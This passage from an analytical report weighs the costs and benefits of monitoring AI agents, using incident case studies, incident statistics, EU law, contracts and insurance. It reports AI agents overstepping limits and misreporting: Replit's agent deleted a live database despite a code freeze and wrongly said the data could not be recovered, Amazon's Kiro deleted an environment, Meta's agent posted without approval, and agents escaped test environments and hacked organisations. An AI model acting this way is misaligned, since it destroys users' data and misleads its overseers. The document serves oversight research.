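| Riskiest 8,000 | 1% | 155 | 76 | 13 hours | about 2 |

Checking only the riskiest actions needs about a fiftieth of the staff and still catches 76 of the 100 harmful actions. This strongly supports matching monitoring to risk, as long as the bank can tell in advance which actions are risky. If only 30 of the harmful actions were among the 8,000 checked, the monitor would catch about 28.

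Even 105 reviewers might be worth paying for. At €30 an hour, they would cost about €25,000 a day, or €266 for each harmful action they caught. That is too much if the typical harmful action is a wrong €60 refund, but cheap if it is a €50,000 payment to the wrong supplier. The bank may also need compliance experts, who cost more and take longer than five minutes per review.

Better agents make review less efficient. If the bank's agents took only ten harmful actions a day, the first monitor would still raise about 10,000 alerts, and each harmful action caught would cost over €2,600. Review is more efficient for the retailer because 2% of its refunds are wrong, so about a third of its alerts flag actual errors.

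Fewer alerts would also help reviewers do their job. Grafana Labs' *Observability Survey* collected 1,363 responses about monitoring ordinary software. The most common answer for the biggest obstacle to responding faster to incidents was alert fatigue, at 30%.

Anthropic avoids most human review in Claude Code by sending a blocked action back to the agent with the reason, so the agent can look for a safer way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At the check's false positive rate of 0.4%, the bank would still have about 4,000 false alerts a day, but most would make the agent retry instead of taking up five minutes of somebody's time. This works well for programming, where there is often another way to do the job, but less well for refunds, because an agent has no safer way to pay an honest customer.

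### Engineering and delay

Engineering has no list price, but its cost is largely fixed, so small deployers pay more per conversation. Suppose monitoring costs €10,000 to set up and €1,000 a month to maintain. In the first year, that comes to less than 2 cents per conversation for the retailer, but about 37 cents for the shop with 5,000 conversations a month.

In the Grafana Labs survey, 38% of respondents named complexity among their biggest concerns about observability, and 31% named cost. Those who ran their own systems were the most likely to name complexity, while those who bought a hosted service were the most likely to name cost. Langfuse's software is free for companies that run it on their own servers, but they then need engineers to maintain it.

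Changing models adds to the work of monitoring. Datadog found that more than 70% of its customers using AI used three or more models. An engineer who tunes a monitor to one model's behavior can't assume it will work equally well on another.

Delay grows with the number of actions an agent takes. If each check takes half a second, the headphones refund takes 1.5 seconds longer, which the customer may not notice. A programming agent that makes 400 tool calls would take over three minutes longer. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower checks in the background, so the user doesn't wait but the company can still step in. This is reasonable for text, but a payment may have gone through by the time the check finishes. The retailer could make only refunds wait for a check and let order lookups go ahead.

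### Cheaper checks and more agents

The amount of text that monitors have to process is growing. Datadog reports that over a year, the average number of tokens per request doubled for the median customer and quadrupled for the heaviest users. The share of organisations using agent frameworks rose from about 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% in early 2026. These figures cover Datadog's customers, who tend to take software more seriously than most companies do.

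Suppose a company's agents handle twice as many requests and each run is twice as long. A monitor that reads everything once then has four times as much to read, so the price per token has to fall by three-quarters to keep the bill the same. If the monitor re-reads the whole run at every step, each run costs about four times as much to check, and the total bill rises about eightfold.

Anthropic's savings were much larger than that, so the cost of automatic checks can probably fall faster than agents' work grows, at least for developers who can use probes. Monitors can also skip some of the growth, because 69% of the text that models read in Datadog's data was standing instructions, which don't need to be checked each time.

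Human review is a bigger problem because wages don't fall. If the bank's agents take twice as many actions, the bank has to halve its monitor's false positive rate to keep the same number of reviewers. Making review cheaper therefore mostly means reducing false positives.

That could change the retailer's decision about its customers' addresses. It declined to check every outgoing message because the check cost €6,000 a month and saved it only €1,800. With the small open model, computing would cost only about €200. If the monitor stopped the same 90 leaks and wrongly flagged 0.5% of conversations, reviewing the alerts at three minutes each would take about 30 hours and cost roughly €900. Buying the check would then be in the retailer's own interest, provided engineering cost less than about €700 a month. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2%, review alone would cost over €3,000 and the retailer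 would decline again.

A small shop can already afford to keep records and set a few fixed rules, such as a limit on refunds, but it will struggle to pay for its own engineers, so it will mostly depend on the checks that developers and software sellers build into their products. The retailer can afford to have a second model check all its conversations if it keeps false positives low. A large bank can easily afford storage and automatic checks, but it has to decide which actions justify a reviewer's time.

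## What agent failures have cost, and whether monitoring would have helped

To set a monitoring budget, the retailer and the bank need to know what agents' failures cost and how many of those failures a monitor would stop. Four incidents between July 2025 and October 2026 are documented well enough to examine. They involved Amazon, Meta, the coding platform Replit and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the damage ranged from one interrupted service to billions of dollars stolen.

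### Replit's deleted database

Replit's agent builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using it to build an app when it deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, but the freeze apparently consisted only of instructions, which the agent didn't follow. SaaStr says Lemkin's side gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent also had direct access to the live database during development, and it ran the destructive commands after its queries returned no results. SaaStr accepts part of the blame because its staff had never considered that the preview and development versions would share one database.

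Lemkin seems to have found the deletion without any alert from Replit, and the agent confirmed it when questioned. The agent also wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund and an investigation, and said the company had begun that weekend to separate customers' development databases from their live ones. Replit's documentation now says that a published app uses one database and the editor, where the agent works, uses another. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was also working after the incident on staging environments, where customers can test changes before they go live.

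Separate databases would almost certainly have prevented the loss, and a rule blocking deletions during a freeze would very likely have prevented it too. Replit could build the separation once for all its customers, and it started doing so within days, so money was probably not the main obstacle. Better records would not have stopped the deletion, though a message from Replit's own software about the rollback might have saved Lemkin some time and worry.

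### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS customers in part of China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their AWS spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

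Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would for such changes. A senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon disputes much of this. It blames user error, a misconfigured role that gave the engineer too much access, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also says that no customers contacted it about the interruption, and that the claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false". It had told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect any AWS service that customers use, so the dispute may be partly about what counts as AWS.

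Both accounts, however, include an engineer whose permissions were too broad. They differ on whether the result counts as an AI failure, which matters for Amazon's reputation but hardly changes the remedy. Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Narrower permissions would very likely have prevented the outage. Requiring a second engineer's approval probably would have too, because people tend to read large, unusual requests, such as deleting a live environment, before approving them. Amazon had enough information to write an internal postmortem, so a lack of records was not the main problem. It is unclear whether a faster alert would have shortened the 13-hour outage, because rebuilding the system may have taken most of that time.

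### Meta's exposed data

In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had asked on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. Another employee followed the answer, which was partly wrong, and for nearly two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data without authorisation.

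Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, Sev 1. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta had no evidence that anyone exploited the access. If that is right, the direct loss was small, but the people whose data was exposed bore the risk.

A Meta spokesperson quoted in Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The answer carried an AI label, and the spokesperson said the incident would have been avoided if the engineer who followed it had done further checks. VentureBeat's summary, that the agent passed every identity check and still exposed data, leaves out that an engineer acted on the answer.

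The human step makes the incident hard for an agent monitor to catch. The trace would show the agent reading a question and posting a reply, which looks harmless unless the monitor detects that the technical advice is wrong. Holding the post until the first engineer approved it would have helped only if that engineer had spotted the mistake, and nobody outside Meta can know how likely that was.

Checking the change itself seems more promising. Software can hold an employee's action for a second opinion if it would suddenly give many colleagues access to sensitive data, whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. This would probably have prevented the exposure, but that is also a guess, because Meta has not published which setting the employee changed. It is also unclear from the press accounts how Meta noticed the exposure or what it changed afterwards.

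### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. Binance's initial report, summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), describes a campaign that lasted months. In June, one engineer installed software that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected this, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets. In September, they compromised another engineer's computer through a fake job interview.

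On 20 October the attackers used the AI tool and the second engineer's computer to take control of two more engineers' computers, one of which had permission to deploy software. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to reach the system that authorises transfers. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) notes that the report does not explain which function of the AI tool they abused. The tool may have been an agent acting on their instructions or an ordinary assistant with a security flaw, so this case is weaker evidence about agents than the other three.

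Binance's security software did not detect the malicious program from the job interview. The internal alert came only after the first large transfers, according to Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, and the thieves moved more money while staff were starting to investigate. Suspending withdrawals did not stop the theft, because the thieves had set up permissions on the Ethereum blockchain that worked independently of Binance's withdrawal system. Staff had to devise a special procedure to cancel those permissions, and finished at 00:10 UTC, about four hours after the first transfer.

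Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, so even irreversible payments can sometimes be recovered if others act quickly. Binance paid for the rest itself. The Block's *Binance* puts the loss at about 4% of the exchange's holdings and reports that withdrawals began to reopen on 1 November. Customers kept their money but could not withdraw it for a few days.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said that the other parts of the attack needed no AI and that the permissions for deploying software were too broad, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. In ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*, Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security called it "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transfer. Both comments suggest that narrower permissions would have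 made the theft much harder, though these attackers were patient and might have found another route.

There were nine days in which monitoring could have helped. Suppose a monitor on the AI tool had a 20% chance of flagging the misuse on 20 October, and staff had a 50% chance of understanding the alert and responding in time. The monitor would then have had a 10% chance of preventing a loss of $3.49 billion, net of frozen assets, for an expected saving of $349 million. But Binance had to set its monitoring budget before it knew about the attack. If it had put the chance of such a theft at 1% a year, the monitor would have been worth about $3.5 million a year, or $349,000 if it had put the chance at 0.1%. Even the largest theft on record can therefore justify either a large budget or a fairly modest one, depending on a probability that nobody knows well.

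### Records, enforcement or narrower permissions

| Incident | Better records and alerts | Blocking or approval | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Might have sped up recovery (guess) | Very likely to prevent it | Almost certain to prevent it |
| Amazon | Might have shortened the outage (guess) | Likely to prevent it | Very likely to prevent it |
| Meta | Might have shortened the exposure (guess) | Likely, if applied to the employee's change (guess) | Likely, if applied to the employee (guess) |
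| Binance | Some chance during the nine days (guess) | Some chance, if applied to large transfers (guess) | Likely to make it much harder (guess) |

The pattern supports the view that companies should spend more on prevention and less on recording. The safeguards missing at Replit and Amazon were also older than AI agents. Engineers had long kept test systems apart from live ones and asked a colleague to approve risky changes. Srikumar and Nguyen's objection that limits cover only predictable failures is therefore weak for these two incidents.

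It is stronger for the other two. Restricting permissions looks like a better safeguard in hindsight, because everyone now knows which permission mattered. Before October, the one on the Binance engineer's computer was among a great many at the company, and somebody presumably needed it for work.

Lists of famous incidents also omit the failures that monitoring is best at finding. For example, newspapers won't report the retailer's wrong refunds, even though they cost it €12,000 a month. A deleted database makes the news because the loss is sudden and obvious, but an alert usually comes too late to prevent such a sudden loss.

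### Evidence that monitoring reduces losses

Binance says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of which used similar methods. Some of them would presumably have cost it money, so its monitoring may well have paid for itself many times over. Yet even if the October theft was the only one of 58 attempts to succeed, stopping 98% of them did not prevent a record loss. When a few failures account for most of the damage, the share of attacks or errors that a monitor catches is a poor measure of its value.

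Controlled tests are more reliable but measure something narrower. In Anthropic's test, an automatic check stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. This shows that a check can catch dangerous actions, but the test didn't measure how much money a company would save. That also depends on how often agents attempt such actions and how much each one costs.

Comparing failure rates across companies, or across agents within a company, can easily make monitoring look ineffective, because the riskiest agents tend to get the most monitoring. Suppose a company has 100 agents that make payments and 100 that summarise documents. Without monitoring, the payment agents would have 20 serious failures a year and the document agents two. If the company monitors only the payment agents and this halves their failures to ten, they still fail five times as often as the unmonitored document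 agents.

A company can avoid this problem by choosing at random which actions to check. The retailer could have its second model read a random half of the month's refund requests before payment, then have staff audit 1,000 requests from each half. If the model stops three-quarters of wrong refunds, the auditors should find about 20 wrong payments in the unchecked sample and five in the checked one. That difference of 15 is about three times its standard error of roughly √(20 + 5) = 5, so chance would rarely produce it. At three minutes per request, the audit would take 100 hours.

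The same method is impractical for rare disasters. Suppose one company in 1,000 suffers a ruinous agent failure each year, and monitoring halves the risk. In a one-year study of 1,000 monitored and 1,000 unmonitored companies, researchers would expect half a disaster among the monitored companies and one among the unmonitored. To expect a difference of even two standard errors, they would need about 24,000 companies in each group. Companies can measure whether monitoring reduces common errors, but for rare disasters they have to rely on tests, near misses and judgement.

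### Whether incidents change spending

Srikumar and Nguyen expect companies either to start building monitoring now or to wait until a prominent public failure forces them to. Binance fits the second path. It is investing more in AI-enabled detection and working on a security research fund, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026). The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) adds that the company has rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls.

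Binance already had monitoring, though. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, credits the company with more than 100 AI models that blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds between early 2025 and early 2026. Those models mainly protected customers from scams. The thieves came in through the company's own engineers and tools, so Binance may have lacked monitoring there.

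Replit and Amazon responded mostly by adding limits and approval requirements. These changes may help more than extra monitoring would, but they would barely show up in a monitoring budget.

Outsiders also have difficulty establishing what a company changed. Amazon's retail website had several outages in March 2026. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) then reported a new approval rule, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) described a similar shift. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false and said it had only updated its internal guidance.

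Even a confirmed increase in monitoring spending after an incident may have other causes. Suppose a company raises its monitoring budget from €100,000 to €180,000 in the year after an incident, while similar companies without incidents raise theirs from €100,000 to €150,000. The incident then explains about €30,000 of the increase, and the company would probably have added the other €50,000 anyway.

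Companies seem to learn less from other companies' incidents than from their own. The Replit case was widely reported in July 2025, yet five months later, engineers at Amazon let an agent delete a live environment without a second person's approval. One example can't establish a general rule, but this one suggests that a single public failure may not raise spending across the industry.

### What incident databases count

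Public databases offer researchers more cases, but they mostly collect news stories, and several reports can rely on the same person's account. The AI Incident Database's record of the Replit case, for example, includes The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), which drew on Lemkin's account.

The OECD's monitor covers much more than failures, so counting every entry as an agent failure would give too high a number. Besides the entry about fraud that Binance's AI prevented, it includes OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), about a Binance service that lets customers' AI agents trade cryptocurrency. That entry warns that the service has no built-in loss limits, but describes only potential harm.

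The summaries can also be inaccurate. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), which is labelled "AI generated", attributes the incident partly to "Meta's OpenClaw". The Information had reported that the agent was an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. By contrast, Knowles's *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (2026) makes clear that an engineer exposed the data after following the agent's guidance.

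Companies influence the count of AI incidents when they decide what caused a failure. Before a meeting about Amazon's retail outages, an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but somebody later deleted the reference to AI, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that the underlying cause was unrelated to AI. A database could count the outages as several AI incidents, one or none, depending on whose description it follows.

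### Why reports cannot give a failure rate

A failure becomes a public incident only if somebody detects it and somebody makes it public. If a company's agents complete N runs, a share f of the runs fail, people detect a share d of the failures, and a share r of those become public, then

public incidents = N × f × d × r.

A database gives the left-hand side of the equation at best. To work out f, a researcher also needs the other three numbers, which companies rarely publish.

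Monitoring raises d, so careful companies can look worse than careless ones.

| | Company A, close monitoring | Company B, little monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 200 |
| Share detected | 80% | 10% |
| Share of detected failures made public | 25% | 25% |
| Public incidents | 20 | 5 |

Company A has half as many failures as company B but four times as many public incidents. If B bought the same monitoring as A and its failures fell by half to 100, its public incidents would rise from five to 20. A newspaper might report that B's agents had become four times as dangerous, even though they had half as many failures as before.

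The distortion is smaller for obvious failures, such as Lemkin's empty database, which he would have noticed whatever Replit monitored. It is larger for less visible failures that harm outsiders, such as the retailer's leaked addresses, because the affected customers may never find out. Incident data is therefore least complete for the harm to outsiders that matters most to the incentives argument.

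Employees also affect what gets reported. Segal pointed out that an engineer who picks up malicious software during a job interview may delay reporting it, because doing so means admitting to looking for another job on a work computer. Segal advised companies to promise in advance not to punish such reports. In the Amazon and Meta cases, reporters learned what had happened from employees or internal documents. The Financial Times is less likely to cover a small retailer's failures, so r is probably much lower for most deployers than for large technology companies.

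Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Its report is more useful than most incident reports because it gives the number of runs as well as the number of victims. The review covered only Anthropic's own tests, but deployers could publish the same figures for live agents, along with the share of runs they checked and how many known failures their monitors caught in tests. Outsiders could then estimate a failure rate without penalising the companies that looked hardest.

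## Whether law, contracts and insurance make companies pay for agent failures

A company has more reason to monitor its agents if it has to pay for the harm they do to other people. The online retailer declined to check its outgoing messages because each leaked address cost it only €20, although it cost the customer €100. Suppose a share q of the affected customers claim compensation and recover the full €100. The check costs €6,000 a month and stops 90 leaks, so it is in the retailer's own interest once

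90 × (€20 + q × €100) > €6,000,

which requires q to be above about 47%. Few people will go to that much trouble over €100, and some will never learn that the agent gave away their address.

Companies sometimes have to pay for what their agents tell customers. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, notes that Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot invented. But that passenger knew about the mistake and was willing to fight over it. Regulators and insurers can pressure a company without waiting for each customer to complain.

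### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to them.

The Act's main monitoring duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices (Annex I of the Act). Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The retailer's refund agent almost certainly falls outside both groups. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), transparency duties still apply to such agents. The retailer must therefore tell customers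 that they are dealing with an AI, but these duties don't require it to check the agent's refunds.

Suppose the retailer also has an agent that screens job applicants. This agent is probably high-risk, though Surapani and colleagues note that the Act exempts some systems in listed fields if they pose no significant risk. Draft guidelines from 2026 would make the rules harder to avoid. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) explains that several AI systems influencing one decision would count as a single system, so the retailer couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent collect facts about applicants and another program rank them. DLA Piper (2026) adds that a company advertising a general-purpose product for recruitment may not be able to avoid high-risk status by excluding that use in its terms of service.

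The Act assigns duties to deployers and providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that builds its own recruiting agent is both a provider and a deployer. The duties most relevant to monitoring are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* and the European Commission's *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 72*.

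| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | The system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, partly through measures the deployer carries out | People can detect anomalies, override the system's output and stop it safely |
| 26, deployers' duties | Deployer | Competent staff oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs they control for at least six months |
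| 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's lifetime |

These duties go beyond keeping records. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 72 also requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Very few of the products that Telukunta and colleagues examined could do this.

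However, none of the four articles requires software to check each action before it happens. Surapani and colleagues note that the Act prescribes outcomes, such as traceability and oversight, and leaves the design to companies. The retailer might try to comply by using a trained reviewer and a stop button. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. If the recruiting agent wrongly sends 500 rejection emails overnight, a reviewer who presses the button in the morning can only prevent further emails.

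### Later deadlines and older systems

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. EU legislators thus accepted a version of the argument that monitoring tools and standards need more time.

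Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after sale. It was not postponed, but it probably has little effect yet because the rules that define a high-risk system were. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan the monitoring.

Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruiting agent launched in November 2027 would escape duties that apply to an identical one launched by another company in January 2028. The exemption gives companies a reason not to improve their agents. If a redesign is worth €50,000 a year but brings the agent under rules that cost €80,000 a year to follow, the company will keep the old design. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because companies often change the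 models and tools behind them, and some of those changes could count as significant.

Once the duties apply, their effect will depend on enforcement. The company that bears 30% of its agents' €1,000,000 yearly loss is €60,000 a year better off with the basic package than with full monitoring. If the law required full monitoring, and authorities caught and fined one in 100 offenders each year, the fine would have to exceed €6 million to change the company's choice. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue for breaking these duties, whichever is higher, but for smaller companies the lower figure is the limit. A smaller company with revenue of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000, so full monitoring would save it money only if its chance of being caught exceeded 10% a year.

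### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which the Commission can already enforce. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) explains that they must assess and reduce the risks of their models, document safety tests and report serious incidents.

The first big test may come from the agents that left test environments in summer 2026 and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or possibly January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent them questions and is assessing their replies.

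The inquiry's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On 31 July, a Commission official said the incidents showed the importance of "really putting in place the necessary monitoring activities by the developers", quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

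The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts some research and some lawyers think it doesn't cover models that are still in testing. According to a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico, the rules don't apply during a test, but they do apply once the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If a court accepts that reading, developers will have a strong reason to monitor their test environments, since a 3% fine would be €1.2 billion for a developer with annual revenue of €40 billion. The case would put much less pressure on deployers, because these duties don't apply to a retailer that only uses someone else's model.

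### The voluntary accord in the United States

In September 2026, leaders of large technology companies signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland) reports that the accord recommends four layers of controls but has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding".

On 3 December, the administration agreed deadlines with six of the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, they are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are also to announce by then a process for setting up internal controls, partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards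 for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

That commitment on unexpected access is close to what this reference calls agent monitoring. An auditor might find out whether a company's controls work by examining traces and trying to get past the controls, but would learn much less by only reading the company's policies. No court can enforce the accord's dates. The accord may also change less than it seems to, because several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to using independent evaluators, as Eastland notes. It places no requirements on the thousands of companies that deploy the models.

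### Product liability for software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

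Several of the changes give software makers a reason to keep monitoring after a sale. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a later update, or from the lack of a security or safety update, while the software is still under its control. Makers also can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

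Records also become more important, because a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. This could discourage a maker from keeping traces that might be used against it. But courts can also presume a defect when one is likely but too technically complex for the injured person to prove, and a maker without traces would then find it hard to defend itself.

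The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A family may therefore have a claim under the directive if a defective home assistant deletes its photographs, but a company has none if an agent deletes its database. The directive also excludes purely financial loss and breaches of privacy, so it would not help a customer whose refund an agent wrongly refused, or one whose address it leaked. The customer whose address was leaked could claim under the GDPR, but would first have to find out about the leak and decide that a claim was worth the trouble.

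The directive therefore puts more pressure on companies that sell agents to consumers than on those that use agents in their own business. A retailer that deploys a customer-service agent, for example, usually isn't selling it as a product.

### How contracts limit what sellers owe

When an agent harms a business, the business's contract with its supplier mostly determines how much it can recover from that supplier. AWS's standard Customer Agreement, as published in 2025, is typical. It limited AWS's total liability to what the customer had paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months, and excluded indirect losses, including lost profits.

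Suppose the retailer pays €1,500 a month under similar terms for a service that checks refunds, and a fault in the service lets through €200,000 of fraudulent claims. The retailer could recover at most €18,000, or 9% of its loss, even if the seller was clearly at fault.

Sellers have a reasonable argument for such caps. They can't easily tell whether a customer is using a €1,500 service to protect small refunds or million-euro payments, and without a cap they would have to charge every customer for the risk created by the most reckless ones. The cap also leaves most of the loss with the retailer, which knows its own business and chooses how closely to monitor the agent.

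But it weakens the seller's reason to improve the checks that only the seller can improve. If preventing the fault cost €30,000 and this retailer were the only customer affected, the seller would rather pay the €18,000. The incentive is stronger when many customers depend on the same service. A fault affecting 1,000 similar customers could cost the seller up to €18 million, plus lost business. Caps therefore weaken incentives most when failures are unusual or affect only a few customers.

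### What insurers cover

Insurance can strengthen or weaken a company's reason to monitor. Suppose a company is liable for all the losses its agents cause, expected to be €1,000,000 a year, and insures them fully for a premium of the same amount. Monitoring would cost €200,000 and halve the loss. If the premium stays the same whatever the company does, the insurer gets the whole saving, and the company has no reason to monitor. If the insurer instead reduces the premium by €500,000 for monitored agents, the company gains €300,000 by monitoring them.

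To offer a discount for monitoring, an insurer has to know how much loss the monitoring prevents, and it has little data. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that there are relatively few past claims involving AI, which makes the risk hard to price.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes standard American wording, available since January 2026, that lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Before that, policies often covered AI losses by not mentioning them. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, according to aicentral, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so.

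Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover some losses caused by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But the limit for AI claims can be low, perhaps $500,000 on a $5 million policy. The policies also tend to be written for break-ins by an intruder, so they may not pay if the retailer's own agent issues wrong refunds with valid credentials. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the specialist insurer Armilla, told Reuters that cases without a conventional attacker are the harder ones.

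An insurance exclusion can encourage a company to monitor its agents, because the company then bears the loss itself, but only if it knows about the exclusion and can pay for the harm. Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies and that many have lost their cover. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, so it benefits if they want to price these risks more carefully. If a company's agents cause €10 million of harm and it has only €2 million, the other €8 million falls on the victims, and the company has no financial reason to prevent that part.

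Exclusions don't reward careful companies, either. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, aicentral reports. But they fear a fault in one widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once. An insurer with that worry may exclude the retailer's agent from coverage however well the retailer monitors it.

Specialist insurance policies come closest to requiring better controls. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before agreeing to insure it and checks whether the customer manages risk according to international standards. Those standards may well include monitoring, but the article mentions no requirement to monitor the agent throughout the policy. The insurer can't learn from an initial check whether anyone still reads the alerts six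 months later. A policy could require the customer to report each quarter how many planted errors its monitor had caught.

The market for specialist AI insurance is also small. Newsmax cites a Deloitte projection that premiums could reach $4.8 billion worldwide by 2032, while Reuters puts the cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025. For now, most deployers probably don't have an insurer that asks detailed questions about their agents.

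### Paperwork and working controls

Rules can make companies spend money on documents that don't prevent failures. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the letter of a record-keeping rule and still be useless for oversight. If the recruiting agent records only "applicant 418, rejected, 10:42", the retailer has a log of the event, but a reviewer can't tell whether the agent rejected the applicant for lacking a qualification or for having a foreign name.

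The Act's defenders can reply that such a log would not be enough, because oversight is a separate duty. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also distinguishes logging from oversight. But an inspector can check within minutes that a log exists, while finding out whether reviewers catch bad decisions takes much longer. A company that expects short inspections may therefore spend more on logging than on effective review.

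IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often cite an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends that they name the reviewer, state what that person can decide and what triggers an intervention, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It also says that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question. These measures are still documentation, but a named reviewer with the authority to stop the agent is more useful than an organisational chart.

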